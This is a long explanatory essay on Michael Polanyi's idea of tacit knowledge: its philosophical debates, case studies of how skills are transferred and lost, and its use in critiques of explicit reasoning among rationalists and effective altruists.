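# Tacit knowledge: Polanyi's idea and its use against purely explicit reasoning

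## What did Polanyi mean by knowing more than we can tell?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. Cyclists keep their balance, and experienced doctors recognise a disease at the bedside, without being able to explain fully how they do it. Explicit knowledge is set down in words, numbers or rules that another person can use. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a chemist from Budapest who turned to philosophy, popularised the distinction. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003), he earned doctorates in medicine and physical science, did research in Berlin, emigrated to Britain when Hitler came to power, and held a chair of physical chemistry at Manchester, which he exchanged for one in social sciences in 1948. He developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), partly while arguing against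 philosophers who wanted science to rest on explicit rules and against advocates of centrally planned research.

The essayists Cedric Chin and Samo Burja later brought Polanyi's idea to a wide readership, and people now use it in arguments about three overlapping groups. Rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, study how to reason and decide better. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Critics use the idea of tacit knowledge to argue that rationalists and effective altruists rely too heavily on stated reasons. In alignment research, the idea supports the view that newcomers need a mentor.

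Much of Polanyi's idea rests on one phrase in *The Tacit Dimension*, where he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (p. 4, cited in Ray, 2009, *Rethinking Polanyi's concept of tacit knowledge*). Few people would deny this, but the word "can" leaves much of its meaning open. Polanyi seldom defined his terms and let usage establish their sense, as Gulick remarks in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*.

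### Attending to one thing by relying on another

The theory is clearest in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), published four years before the famous phrase. The paper begins with a puzzle about skills. A swimmer may not know, or may be quite wrong about, what keeps her afloat. Yet she coordinates the right movements, so in some sense she must know them.

Polanyi's solution is that people are aware of things in two ways. They have focal awareness of the thing they are attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the clues or movements they rely on while attending to something else. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, repeats one of Polanyi's favourite examples, a carpenter driving in a nail. The carpenter watches the nail and uses the feeling of the handle pressing against his palm to guide the next blow, but he does not examine that feeling. Polanyi called the fusing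 of many such clues into one perception or performance "integration", and the bearing of a clue on the whole its "meaning". In his mature usage, tacit knowing covers both the clues and their integration.

From this he concluded that attending to the parts disrupts the performance, because nobody can rely on a clue for the sake of something else while attending exclusively to the clue itself. A pianist who turns her attention from the music to her fingers stumbles, and a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times, listening to the sound, will notice it lose its meaning. It is close to true by definition that exclusive attention to the fingers leaves none for the music, but the claim that a little attention to them does harm is empirical, and Polanyi gave examples of it but no measurements. He allowed that analysing one's movements can help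 in training, provided the learner puts them back together afterwards.

Using a probe shows how integration changes experience. Someone feeling his way blindfolded with a stick at first notices only jerks against his hand. With practice, he begins to feel the far end of the stick knocking against objects. He still has the sensations in his palm, but he now experiences them as information about something a metre away. A dentist exploring a cavity does the same. Polanyi described this as "dwelling in" the tool, and he thought people dwell in words and theories in much the same way.

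Recognising faces is a purely intellectual skill with the same structure. We recognise an acquaintance at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi mentions that British police assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, and that even then the picture could be only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

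In medical diagnosis, unlike in recognising a face, the clues can begin as explicit knowledge. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but Polanyi thought the list useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it to patients. Tsoukas recounts an example from Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge*, in which a student takes a course in reading chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs with some blotches between them, and suspects the experts of making things up. With perseverance, he stops noticing the ribs and starts to see the lungs, with their scars and signs of infection, as what he learnt from the lectures becomes part of how he sees.

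Tacit knowledge need not be unconscious. In Polanyi's account, focal awareness is always conscious, while subsidiary awareness ranges from the vivid to the wholly inaccessible. A clue is subsidiary because of its function, not because of how strongly the person senses it. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but cannot say what principle keeps him upright. At the other extreme, Polanyi cites experiments by Hefferline and his collaborators, whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical current a million times.

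Polanyi applied his theory to explicit statements as well as skills. Maps are among the most explicit forms of knowledge, but to use one, a traveller must find her position on it, find the route, and match the route to the streets in front of her. Written instructions for map-reading would be another text she had to understand and apply. The same is true of scientific laws. To predict a planet's position with Newton's equations, someone must take instrument readings and then judge whether a small mismatch between prediction and observation matters. Polanyi concluded, in a passage that Ray quotes, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that the ideal of strictly explicit knowledge contradicts itself.

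Polanyi extended the point to scientific discovery. A scientist who chooses a good problem senses that there is something to find before knowing what it is, and then feels, rightly or wrongly, that the solution is getting nearer. Polanyi considered this one of the most striking cases of tacit knowing because the scientist is attending to something not yet found.

### A rule that every cyclist obeys

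The bicycle was Polanyi's standard example, and it repays some arithmetic. Suppose a rider travels at speed *v* round a curve of radius *r*, leaning inwards at an angle *θ* from the vertical. Gravity tends to tip her further over, with a turning effect about the tyres proportional to *g* sin *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). The motion round the curve tends to bring her upright, with an effect proportional to (*v*²/*r*) cos *θ*. She holds her lean when the two are equal, that is, when

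*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*).

At a lean of 5 degrees and a speed of 5 metres per second, an easy cycling pace, the radius is about 29 metres. At 2.5 metres per second it is about 7 metres. Halving the speed divides the radius by four, so slow riders have to weave sharply. Polanyi expressed the same rule in words in *Personal Knowledge*, writing that for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the path (1/*r*) varies inversely with the square of the speed.

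Every competent cyclist conforms to this rule, at least approximately, but very few have heard of it, and hearing of it does not enable anyone to ride. The learner has no instrument for measuring the lean, and no time to do the calculation, because a small uncorrected lean in a body balanced about a metre above the ground grows nearly threefold in a third of a second. Tsoukas gives two further reasons, both from Polanyi. First, a rule guides action only once the learner has absorbed it so thoroughly that she no longer attends to it. Second, this rule omits many particulars on which riding also depends. For instance, it specifies the curve that will hold a lean, but not how to move the handlebars and the body to get onto that curve.

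A more useful instruction is to steer into the fall. According to a popular explanation from the University of Cambridge, riders do this all the time without thinking. When they tip to the right, they steer a little to the right, which moves the wheels back underneath them. Even this is only a partial account of the skill. Cain (2016), in *The mysterious biomechanics of riding*, observes that researchers have used equations to explain how a riderless bicycle can balance itself, but how a human rider controls one remains something of a mystery. Polanyi would have called "steer into the fall" a maxim, his word for a rule that helps only people who can fit it into a practical skill they already partly have. It may well help a child who is already wobbling along, but not someone who has never sat on a bicycle.

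### Weak, middle and strong claims

"Cannot tell" can mean at least three things. The weak claim is that the knower cannot state the knowledge now. The middle claim is that stating it would not give a learner the skill. The strong claim is that nobody could ever state it. Writers who invoke Polanyi often shift between these claims, and his arguments do not support them equally.

The weak claim is secure. Besides the everyday cases, Polanyi could cite an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of these syllables appeared, yet named the wrong syllables when asked. But such knowledge may not stay tacit for long. In a related experiment, some subjects identified the signals and began avoiding the shocks deliberately. They could then tell a newcomer which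 signals to watch for. So the weak claim can be true of a piece of knowledge even when the middle claim is false.

For skills proper, the middle claim looks right, and it is the one Polanyi said he meant. He considered the objection that motion studies, which break a skilled person's movements down into elements, can make part of a skill explicit. He agreed that such studies may identify some of the muscular acts and that a trainer may find them useful. But he replied that the performer knew how to coordinate those acts before anyone had described them, and that a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of combining them. Instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort of his own, and if he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi wrote that this is the sense in which we know things we cannot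 tell. His claim is about what a learner can get from words, and it is compatible with describing a great deal of a skill successfully.

Polanyi also argued for a stronger conclusion, that formal rules always leave something for a tacit act to decide. One of his arguments uses the Ames room, which is built askew so that a boy in the near corner looks taller than a man in the far one. One explanation of the illusion is that we unconsciously infer that the boy is taller from the premises that rooms are rectangular and that his head is nearer the ceiling. But we could equally start from the premise that boys are shorter than men and infer that the room is crooked. The explicit rule does not determine which premise prevails. We see the room as rectangular because of our experience of thousands of half-forgotten ordinary rooms. The example shows that this particular rule is incomplete, but it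 does not rule out a fuller rule that weights each premise according to past experience.

Philosophers disagree about how much his other argument, the one from maps and statements, proves. Yu Zhenhua, in the journal Tradition and Discovery, reports that the Norwegian philosopher Harald Grimen reads Polanyi as making a modest claim, that performers cannot articulate what they rely on while they are relying on it, though an observer could, and so could the performers afterwards. Yu thinks this misses half of Polanyi, who also held that human powers of knowing, inherited from animals without language, always exceed what language can capture. Yu's reading of Polanyi is persuasive, but it does not establish the strong claim that some particular piece of understanding could never be stated. If every statement depends on some unstated understanding in the reader, then no one can make *everything*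 explicit at once, but one might still state each piece in turn while relying on the others. Cannon, in *Construing Polanyi's Tacit Knowing as Knowing by Acquaintance*, is suitably cautious, holding that we can specify some of the clues we rely on, others only with difficulty or vaguely, and still others perhaps not at all.

The development of a bread machine shows how the claims differ in practice. In the 1980s the Japanese firm Matsushita wanted a home machine that kneaded dough properly, so one of its software developers, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker to learn how. She summed up the movement as a "twisting stretch", and after a year of trial and error the engineers reproduced it by fitting special ribs inside the case. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi described this as converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas objects that tacit knowledge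 cannot be converted, only displayed in what people do, and that Tanaka learned far more than her phrase conveys. Each position seems partly right. The team wrote a specification that gave bread of the baker's quality, so the *result* could be put into words. But the phrase meant little to engineers who had never handled dough, and they too had to go to the hotel and knead.

### Knowing how and knowing that

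In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a decade before *Personal Knowledge*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a similar distinction between knowing *that* something is the case and knowing *how* to do something, and denied that the second reduces to the first. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, and if doing it intelligently meant consulting a further rule, nobody would ever get started. This argument is very close to Polanyi's point about maps, and Yu treats tacit knowledge, in one of Polanyi's two senses, as equivalent to Ryle's knowing how. But Polanyi thought Ryle had failed to distinguish relying on something from attending to it, and so had mistaken the workings of the mind for the mind itself, which was like saying that the word "table" is a table.

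Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued from grammar against Ryle's distinction in "Knowing How" (2001). "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "Hannah knows where to catch the bus", which plainly means that she knows a fact, the answer to "where?". By the same reasoning, knowing how to ride means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They denied that Ryle's regress applies to this view, because people act on facts they know without first consulting them. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob need not rehearse the proposition that knobs open doors. They also separated knowing how from being able, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play.

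Stanley and Williamson recognized a difficult case for their account. Hannah, who cannot ride a bicycle, watches a cyclist go by, and a friend tells her, "That is a way for you to ride." She now knows the fact but still does not know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson answered that someone who knows how grasps the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a way tied to action. John Koethe replied in 2002 that it is hard to say what grasping a way of riding practically could be, if not knowing how to ride. If that is what it is, the explanation relies on the notion it was meant to explain.

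Little in Polanyi depends on whether Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. Even if they are, Hannah's friend can point to the relevant fact, and even put it in a sentence, without Hannah becoming able to ride. The middle claim therefore holds either way. Their view does count against the inference from "this is a skill" to "this is not knowledge of any truth", but Polanyi would not have wanted to draw that inference, since he thought tacit knowing put people in touch with reality.

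### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps each from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe with enough effort, but that stays unsaid because of their relationships to one another. According to Commoncog, Chin's website on expertise, the holders may not know how to put it into words or may not want to. For example, a firm may keep a step in its manufacturing process secret from competitors. "Tacit" here means little more than "so far unstated". Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls this category the key to distinguishing the three kinds of tacit knowledge, since it stops people from treating everything unwritten as a mystery.

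Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks the physics of riding can be fully explained, but people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while they ride. On his view, the middle claim is true of cycling but the strong claim is not. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the long struggle to write down expert knowledge as if-then rules shows a structural obstacle, because separate rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. That may explain why lists of if-then rules failed, but it does not show that the knowledge cannot be stated, because if-then rules are only one form of statement. The formula for the cyclist's curve, for example, relates continuously varying quantities in a single line.

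Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals draw on it by taking part. Collins's examples include the rules of a language and the understanding a cyclist needs to ride through traffic, which is separate from the ability to balance. A learner acquires it only by spending time among the people who have it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that researchers decide which papers to take seriously by using judgement formed in the spoken discussions of small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. Collective tacit knowledge comes closest to supporting the strong claim, though it is not clear that it fully does. The experts' knowledge is relational to the extent that the obstacle is nobody writing the discussions down, and a good enough record would capture some of it. It would be harder to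 record what the members have learnt from one another about how to interpret what they hear.

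## How does tacit knowledge pass from one person to another, and how is it lost?

Harry Collins watched physicists trying to pass on tacit knowledge decades before he sorted it into kinds. In 1970 he was looking around the laboratories at the University of Essex for a master's thesis topic when he came across a group trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

### Copying a laser

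The device was the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"), a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this in 1968 by using pulses too short for an arc to form, kept the work classified for two years, and announced it in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique spread to Britain. He asked each laboratory for the names of others and found seven in Britain that had built the laser or were building it. He later interviewed at the five North American laboratories involved in the transfer. The subject suited him because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

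Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. In four of the twelve transfers Collins traced, someone had worked temporarily at another laboratory. A go-between was no help unless he had built a laser himself. Collins twice heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

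Personal contact often failed too. Builders came home from a visit, could not get their laser to work, and had to telephone or go back. One reason was that their teachers did not fully understand the device. One developer had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. In another case, a source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the machining impossible, but another British team had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American team had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

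The lesson of the banister rail fits in one short sentence, "Rough electrodes will do", which would have saved the struggling laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000. Nobody told them because the British laboratories saw one another as competitors and hardly cooperated. Scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and one said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done the thing and never enables anyone else to do it. So a good deal of the missing knowledge was what Collins later called relational, and the early papers were too thin to be a fair test of what writing can convey. A fuller article eventually appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it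 first telephoned the people who had written it to check the tolerances.

Attempts to copy a device can also fail for reasons other than secrecy or papers that leave out details. One British group built what was, as far as they could see, an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up without knowing why. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western physicists did not manage to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor (roughly, how slowly vibrations in it die away) until 1999, about twenty years after the original. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

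### When there is no one left to ask

The laser builders could always telephone someone who had the knowledge they needed, but Samo Burja is concerned with knowledge whose holders have died or will not talk. He calls the knowledge that is not publicly visible "intellectual dark matter", by analogy with astronomy. Physicists infer that dark matter exists because many galaxies would fly apart if they contained only the matter we can see. Burja argues that institutions, likewise, could not work on publicly visible knowledge alone. The three main forms of intellectual dark matter are lost knowledge, proprietary knowledge such as trade secrets, and tacit knowledge.

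Tacit knowledge is especially vulnerable to what Burja calls the succession problem. If a master woodworker fails to pass his skill to the few apprentices in his shop, Burja writes, the knowledge is lost forever, even if the master has written books about it. One reason is that masters do not know what to write down. A toymaker may write careful instructions for carving a wooden horse without realising that the pressure he puts on his tools matters as much as the path they follow. Burja distinguishes lost traditions, which leave no successors and little record, from dead ones, whose surviving texts are read by people who can no longer do what the founders did. Dead traditions are hard to spot because students can repeat a teacher's statements without understanding them, which Burja calls "counterfeit understanding".

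This is plausible, but Burja illustrates it more than he tests it. A reader of *The Succession Problem*, another of his essays, asked for an analysis of real hand-offs, without cherry-picking. The publisher Stripe Press offers the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, as an example. Their workshops thrived for five centuries until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797 and dismantled the guilds, and within a generation the industry had collapsed. But conquest and the end of guild protection would have hurt a luxury trade even if every glassblower had kept his skill.

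Nuclear weapons are a better-documented case. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and interviews with designers to argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Making them again would require something like the original process of invention. Their main evidence is how long copying took. Klaus Fuchs, the spy who hesitated over the photographs in Polanyi's example, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original (MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). Britain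 also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. By the 1990s the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, who insisted that their computer programs did not remove the need for judgement.

The delays have other explanations. The Soviet Union had just been devastated by war, and producing fissile material took a massive effort regardless of design knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and say their findings don't rule out someone making a crude device reasonably quickly. The delays also occurred in countries building their first bomb, so they show that a description is a poor substitute for experience, but not how much knowledge an established nuclear state would lose. Disarmament studies still use the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of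 tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

The dark-matter argument infers hidden knowledge from success that nobody can explain. One reader of Burja's essay raised a more basic objection, asking how anyone could be confident that such success was not luck or fraud, since fraud would look exactly like intellectual dark matter. Another reader replied that the investment fund in question was twenty years old, which mostly ruled out luck, and was open only to current and past employees and their families, which mostly ruled out fraud.

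The answer on fraud is reasonable, since swindlers usually want outsiders' money. The strength of the answer on luck depends on what the fund did in those twenty years. If a fund with no skill has an even chance of beating the market in any one year, it will beat it twenty years running about once in a million attempts, so an unbroken record would be very strong evidence of skill. Surviving for twenty years is much weaker evidence, particularly if people noticed the fund only because it had done well. A better test would be to pick the supposed master first and then track his results, or to check whether the people he trains outperform those he does not.

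### Chin's advice, and a teacher's reply

Cedric Chin is more interested in how a working person can get good at something than in what societies lose. In Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice*, he defines tacit knowledge as "knowledge that cannot be captured through words alone". As a boy he taught several children to cycle in about an hour each. With almost no explanation, he put them on small bicycles and had them push off with their feet, a little further each time, until they could glide for long enough to start pedalling.

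Chin's main example comes from his previous job. Hieu, the technical lead there, could sit in on a meeting about a client's requirements and within minutes sketch the simplest program that would meet them. When Chin designed something, part of it always needed redoing later. He asked Hieu many times how he did it. Hieu told him to plan around the external services that the program relied on, because they carried a lot of risk. When Chin asked why he had not worried about the calendar service, Hieu said he had used it before and thought it was easy. When Chin asked about the inventory service, which the team had never used, Hieu said it was not so important yet and the client might change it. Every answer produced another exception, and Chin came to regard a long list of caveats as a sign of tacit knowledge. He eventually learned by designing software himself and asking Hieu for feedback.

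Hieu's answers are more orderly than Chin suggests, because they all fit one rule, which is to start with whatever is both risky and sure to be needed. But a beginner can't work out from the rule which parts of a new project are risky or which ones the client is likely to drop. Hieu presumably learned that from years of projects that went well or badly. Chin's point still holds if it is read as the middle claim, that his colleagues could explain their judgement but the explanation did not give him their ability.

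Chin accepts what he takes to be the consensus, that people could in principle turn tacit knowledge into instructions but that doing so is very difficult in practice. He gives an example where it worked. Pilots had thought of dogfighting as an art until John Boyd, after a couple of years of teaching and a full year of writing, set out its principles in a manual for the US Air Force. Chin still advises people to pursue the skill itself by finding a master, working under them for a few years, and learning through imitation and feedback. This is sensible for someone building a career, because nobody can count on someone like Boyd appearing in their field. The field as a whole has more reason to attempt a manual, because a good one can serve every pupil who comes later, while an apprenticeship serves only one.

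Justin Skycak, who develops mathematics courses, argues in *Critique of Article* that tacit knowledge exists and matters at an advanced level but is the wrong thing for beginners to pursue. A language learner, for example, does better with some vocabulary and grammar before moving abroad. Skycak pictures a subject as a tree. The trunk consists of basic skills that a teacher can list and teach one by one. Higher up, the skills combine in too many ways to list, and students have to absorb the rest by working through many problems. He thinks teachers stop extending the trunk too early because the work is tedious. He also thinks students pick up much of their tacit knowledge by learning the next explicit skill, as in the saying that calculus is where students learn algebra.

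Skycak builds courses of this kind, so he has an interest in the matter, but he and Chin disagree less than their titles imply. Chin accepts that deliberate practice works in fields with long-established teaching methods, such as music, mathematics and chess, and his readers are mostly programmers, investors and managers. He and Skycak disagree about how many other fields have a trunk that nobody has bothered to write down. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* makes a similar point about learning a science. It responds to a diagram by Ben Reinhardt that presents talking to people as the right way to learn a field and reading its key papers as a misconception. Nintil replies that "learning a field" can mean learning its content, learning who works on what, or learning to do research in it. Papers are much better at teaching the content than the other two.

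### Asking experts about hard cases

Good masters are scarce, so people have looked for substitutes. The psychologist Gary Klein developed an interview technique, the critical decision method, to draw out knowledge that experts do not volunteer. When asked for general principles, experts tend to answer as Hieu did, so Klein's interviewer asks about one difficult incident instead. The interviewer establishes what happened and in what order, then returns to the turning points and asks what the expert noticed, what she expected, and where a novice might have gone wrong.

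Chin recounts an early project of Klein's that shows what such interviews can recover. Shortly after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Klein was assigned to enter Israeli aircraft-maintenance logbooks into an American database. The hope was to replace maintenance officers with an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists. He could fill in about 80 per cent of the forms by formula. He asked the officers how they dealt with the rest, which had gaps or errors. They would look at the damage and see that the aircraft had flown again two days later. If the damage had severed certain lines, the repair would have taken a week or two, so they inferred that it must have spread some other way. Klein reported the formulas and these incidents, and the Air Force concluded that it could not build a system to replace the officers.

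Once an officer has said the inference aloud, it is entirely explicit and anyone can follow it. But nobody could write down in advance all the facts about aircraft and repairs that an officer might need to interpret the next gap in a logbook. Interviews can bring out some of these facts, which is useful for training, but Chin warns that the method takes considerable expertise. Nonaka and Takeuchi, who wrote about the bread machine, treat putting a skill into words as one stage of a cycle. In the other stages, people share skills by working together, combine what they have written, and absorb it again through practice.

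### Watching on video

Burja is more hopeful about film. Julius Yego could find no javelin coach in Kenya, where runners have the prestige, so he studied YouTube recordings of the Norwegian champion Andreas Thorkildsen, took detailed notes and imitated his movements. According to Burja, Yego got a coach only six months before the 2012 Olympics, over a decade after he started, then won the world championship in 2015 and an Olympic silver medal in 2016. Burja argues that cheap cameras, fast internet, search engines and portable screens now let learners partly replicate apprenticeship on a huge scale. A camera may also record things the master does not know he is doing. Burja would like scientists to film their procedures, as the journal JoVE has done since 2006.

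Parker Conley took up the suggestion in a 2024 LessWrong post, "The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject", which collects recordings of skilled people at work, including some recommended by readers. Such a list helps learners find a master to watch, but it doesn't provide a teacher to watch them. Yego could manage without one because a javelin thrower finds out at once how far each throw went. He was also exceptionally gifted, which is why he became known. Many skills give no such measurement, and some hardly show on video, such as the pressure of the toymaker's hand. One of Burja's readers added that rationality training teaches movements of thought, and that the teacher's role is to notice a pupil's subtle mistakes.

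Burja also uses video to explain why the free online university courses of the early 2010s disappointed people. By his figures, 95 per cent of those enrolled failed to complete even one course, and he thinks this is because few people can learn without watching someone skilled. Readers replied that many students never started, and that most people who pay for self-help videos don't finish watching them, which suggests that motivation was the problem. Another reader cited a University of Texas course on energy in which about 5,000 of some 38,000 participants earned a certificate. That is 13 per cent of participants, but also enough students to fill 25 lecture classes of 200. The readers' case is stronger, because most people who search for javelin videos presumably never learn to throw a javelin either, and a fair comparison would need equally determined learners.

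### Training machines on examples

The Air Force was not the only organization that failed to get experts to state their rules, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had foreseen the difficulty. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people see what is relevant in a situation without using rules a programmer could copy. A program with rules for relevance would need further rules for applying them, a regress much like Ryle's. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers cannot automate a task by spelling out its steps if nobody knows what the steps are. Autor used this to explain why computers had taken over routine clerical work sooner than jobs that require judgement or, like cleaning a hotel room, physical adaptability.

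Both arguments are about instructions that people write. Autor noted another route, machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples. Nobody can state a rule that reliably distinguishes cats from dogs, but a neural network trained on labelled pictures can tell them apart. A commenter on Burja's essay compared much of the hidden knowledge in people's heads to the weights of such a network, the numbers that training adjusts, which work even though nobody can read them. The comparison is a good one, since training gets past Polanyi's paradox without making the knowledge explicit. Engineers can copy the weights exactly, so a skill captured in this way is no longer lost when its holder dies. This partly solves Burja's succession problem, but a human apprentice would learn almost nothing from studying the weights.

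Diagnosis, one of Polanyi's own examples, suggests how far this has gone. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The 21 doctors compared with it diagnosed 19.9 per cent correctly, but according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which practising doctors can consult.

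Even so, working out what is wrong in cases like these is a large part of what people used to mean by clinical judgement. But such a case begins after someone has described the patient in words, so the comparison measured what physicians and software do with findings and left out how a physician gets them. At the bedside a doctor first has to notice that a man looks grey, feel whether his abdomen is rigid, decide whether a faint sound in the chest counts as a finding, and win enough of his trust to hear about the symptom he is embarrassed by. Polanyi's student in the X-ray course was stuck at this earlier stage, where he could see only blotches.

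Learners at a laboratory bench also have to do the work with their own hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned novices, in equal proportions, to have access to large language models or only to the internet. They attempted five laboratory tasks, which together made up one workflow, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial cannot establish how much current ones would help.

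## Does tacit knowledge count against explicit reasoning as rationalists and effective altruists practise it?

If people acquire a skill mainly through practice and correction, someone who has it may be unable to justify her judgements to someone who does not. Critics of rationalists and effective altruists build an argument on this:

1. Good judgement often rests on grounds that the judge cannot state.
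2. Explicit analysis gives weight only to grounds that somebody has stated.
3. So people who insist on stated reasons will throw away some good judgements, and will distort others by pushing the judge to invent reasons.

*Explicit Reasoning*, on LessWrong's sister site the Alignment Forum, defines explicit reasoning as the kind people can explain in language, with well-defined terms, well-understood steps, and clear assumptions and conclusions. Polanyi's examples of swimmers and diagnosticians establish the first premise for skills. But they don't show how to tell a good unexplained judgement from a bad one, and if nobody can tell them apart, we may lose little by discarding both.

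### Planned science and planned forests

Polanyi used an early form of this argument. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal called for society to plan research around human needs, and many British scientists agreed with him. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi answered the planners by comparing science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers finish it soonest if they work in sight of one another, each looking for a piece that fits whenever someone else adds one. If a director gave all the orders, the team could use only what that one person saw. The director also could not foresee which research would prove useful. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity, though the atomic bomb provided one within months.

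Most of this concerns knowledge that is scattered among many people or does not exist yet, which is different from knowledge that nobody can state. Polanyi's scientists coordinate by reading one another's published results, which are explicit, but they rely on tacit judgement to decide what to take seriously. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire far more energy than physics allowed. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, yet none of them believed the result or tried to repeat it, and he thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work in the same way, but considered the risk worth taking. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

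James C. Scott made a broader case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge people gain by living and working in a particular place, and argued that officials destroy this knowledge when they simplify a society to measure and control it. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists read, admired the book. His *Book Review* (2017) retells its opening story, in which Prussian foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted Norway spruce in an evenly spaced grid. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and dead wood that fed the soil.

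But people can put a good deal of metis into words. One of Scott's own examples, the advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear, is a good explicit rule. Planners who ignore such advice should have asked for it. Alexander has since argued that relying on intuition or tradition can be rational, and that explicit theories are valuable because other people can build on them. A mining company should hire a prospector who has an unexplained knack for finding diamonds. But a geologist who works out that diamonds turn up where deep crust has reached the surface can teach others to find them, and they can then look for new signs of deep crust or try to make diamonds in a laboratory.

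### Talking well and deciding well

Rationalists have also raised the difficulty among themselves. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, distinguished explicit from tacit rationality. He asked whether a person would learn to make better decisions from a year of studying and discussing LessWrong's core essays or from a year of running a small business. He guessed that the reader would mostly learn to talk intelligently about rationality, while the owner would learn to decide well because her mistakes would show up quickly. His main example was Oprah Winfrey. She credits her success partly to "the energy of the universe", but he thought she must have made thousands of fairly good decisions to get from severe poverty to a billion dollars.

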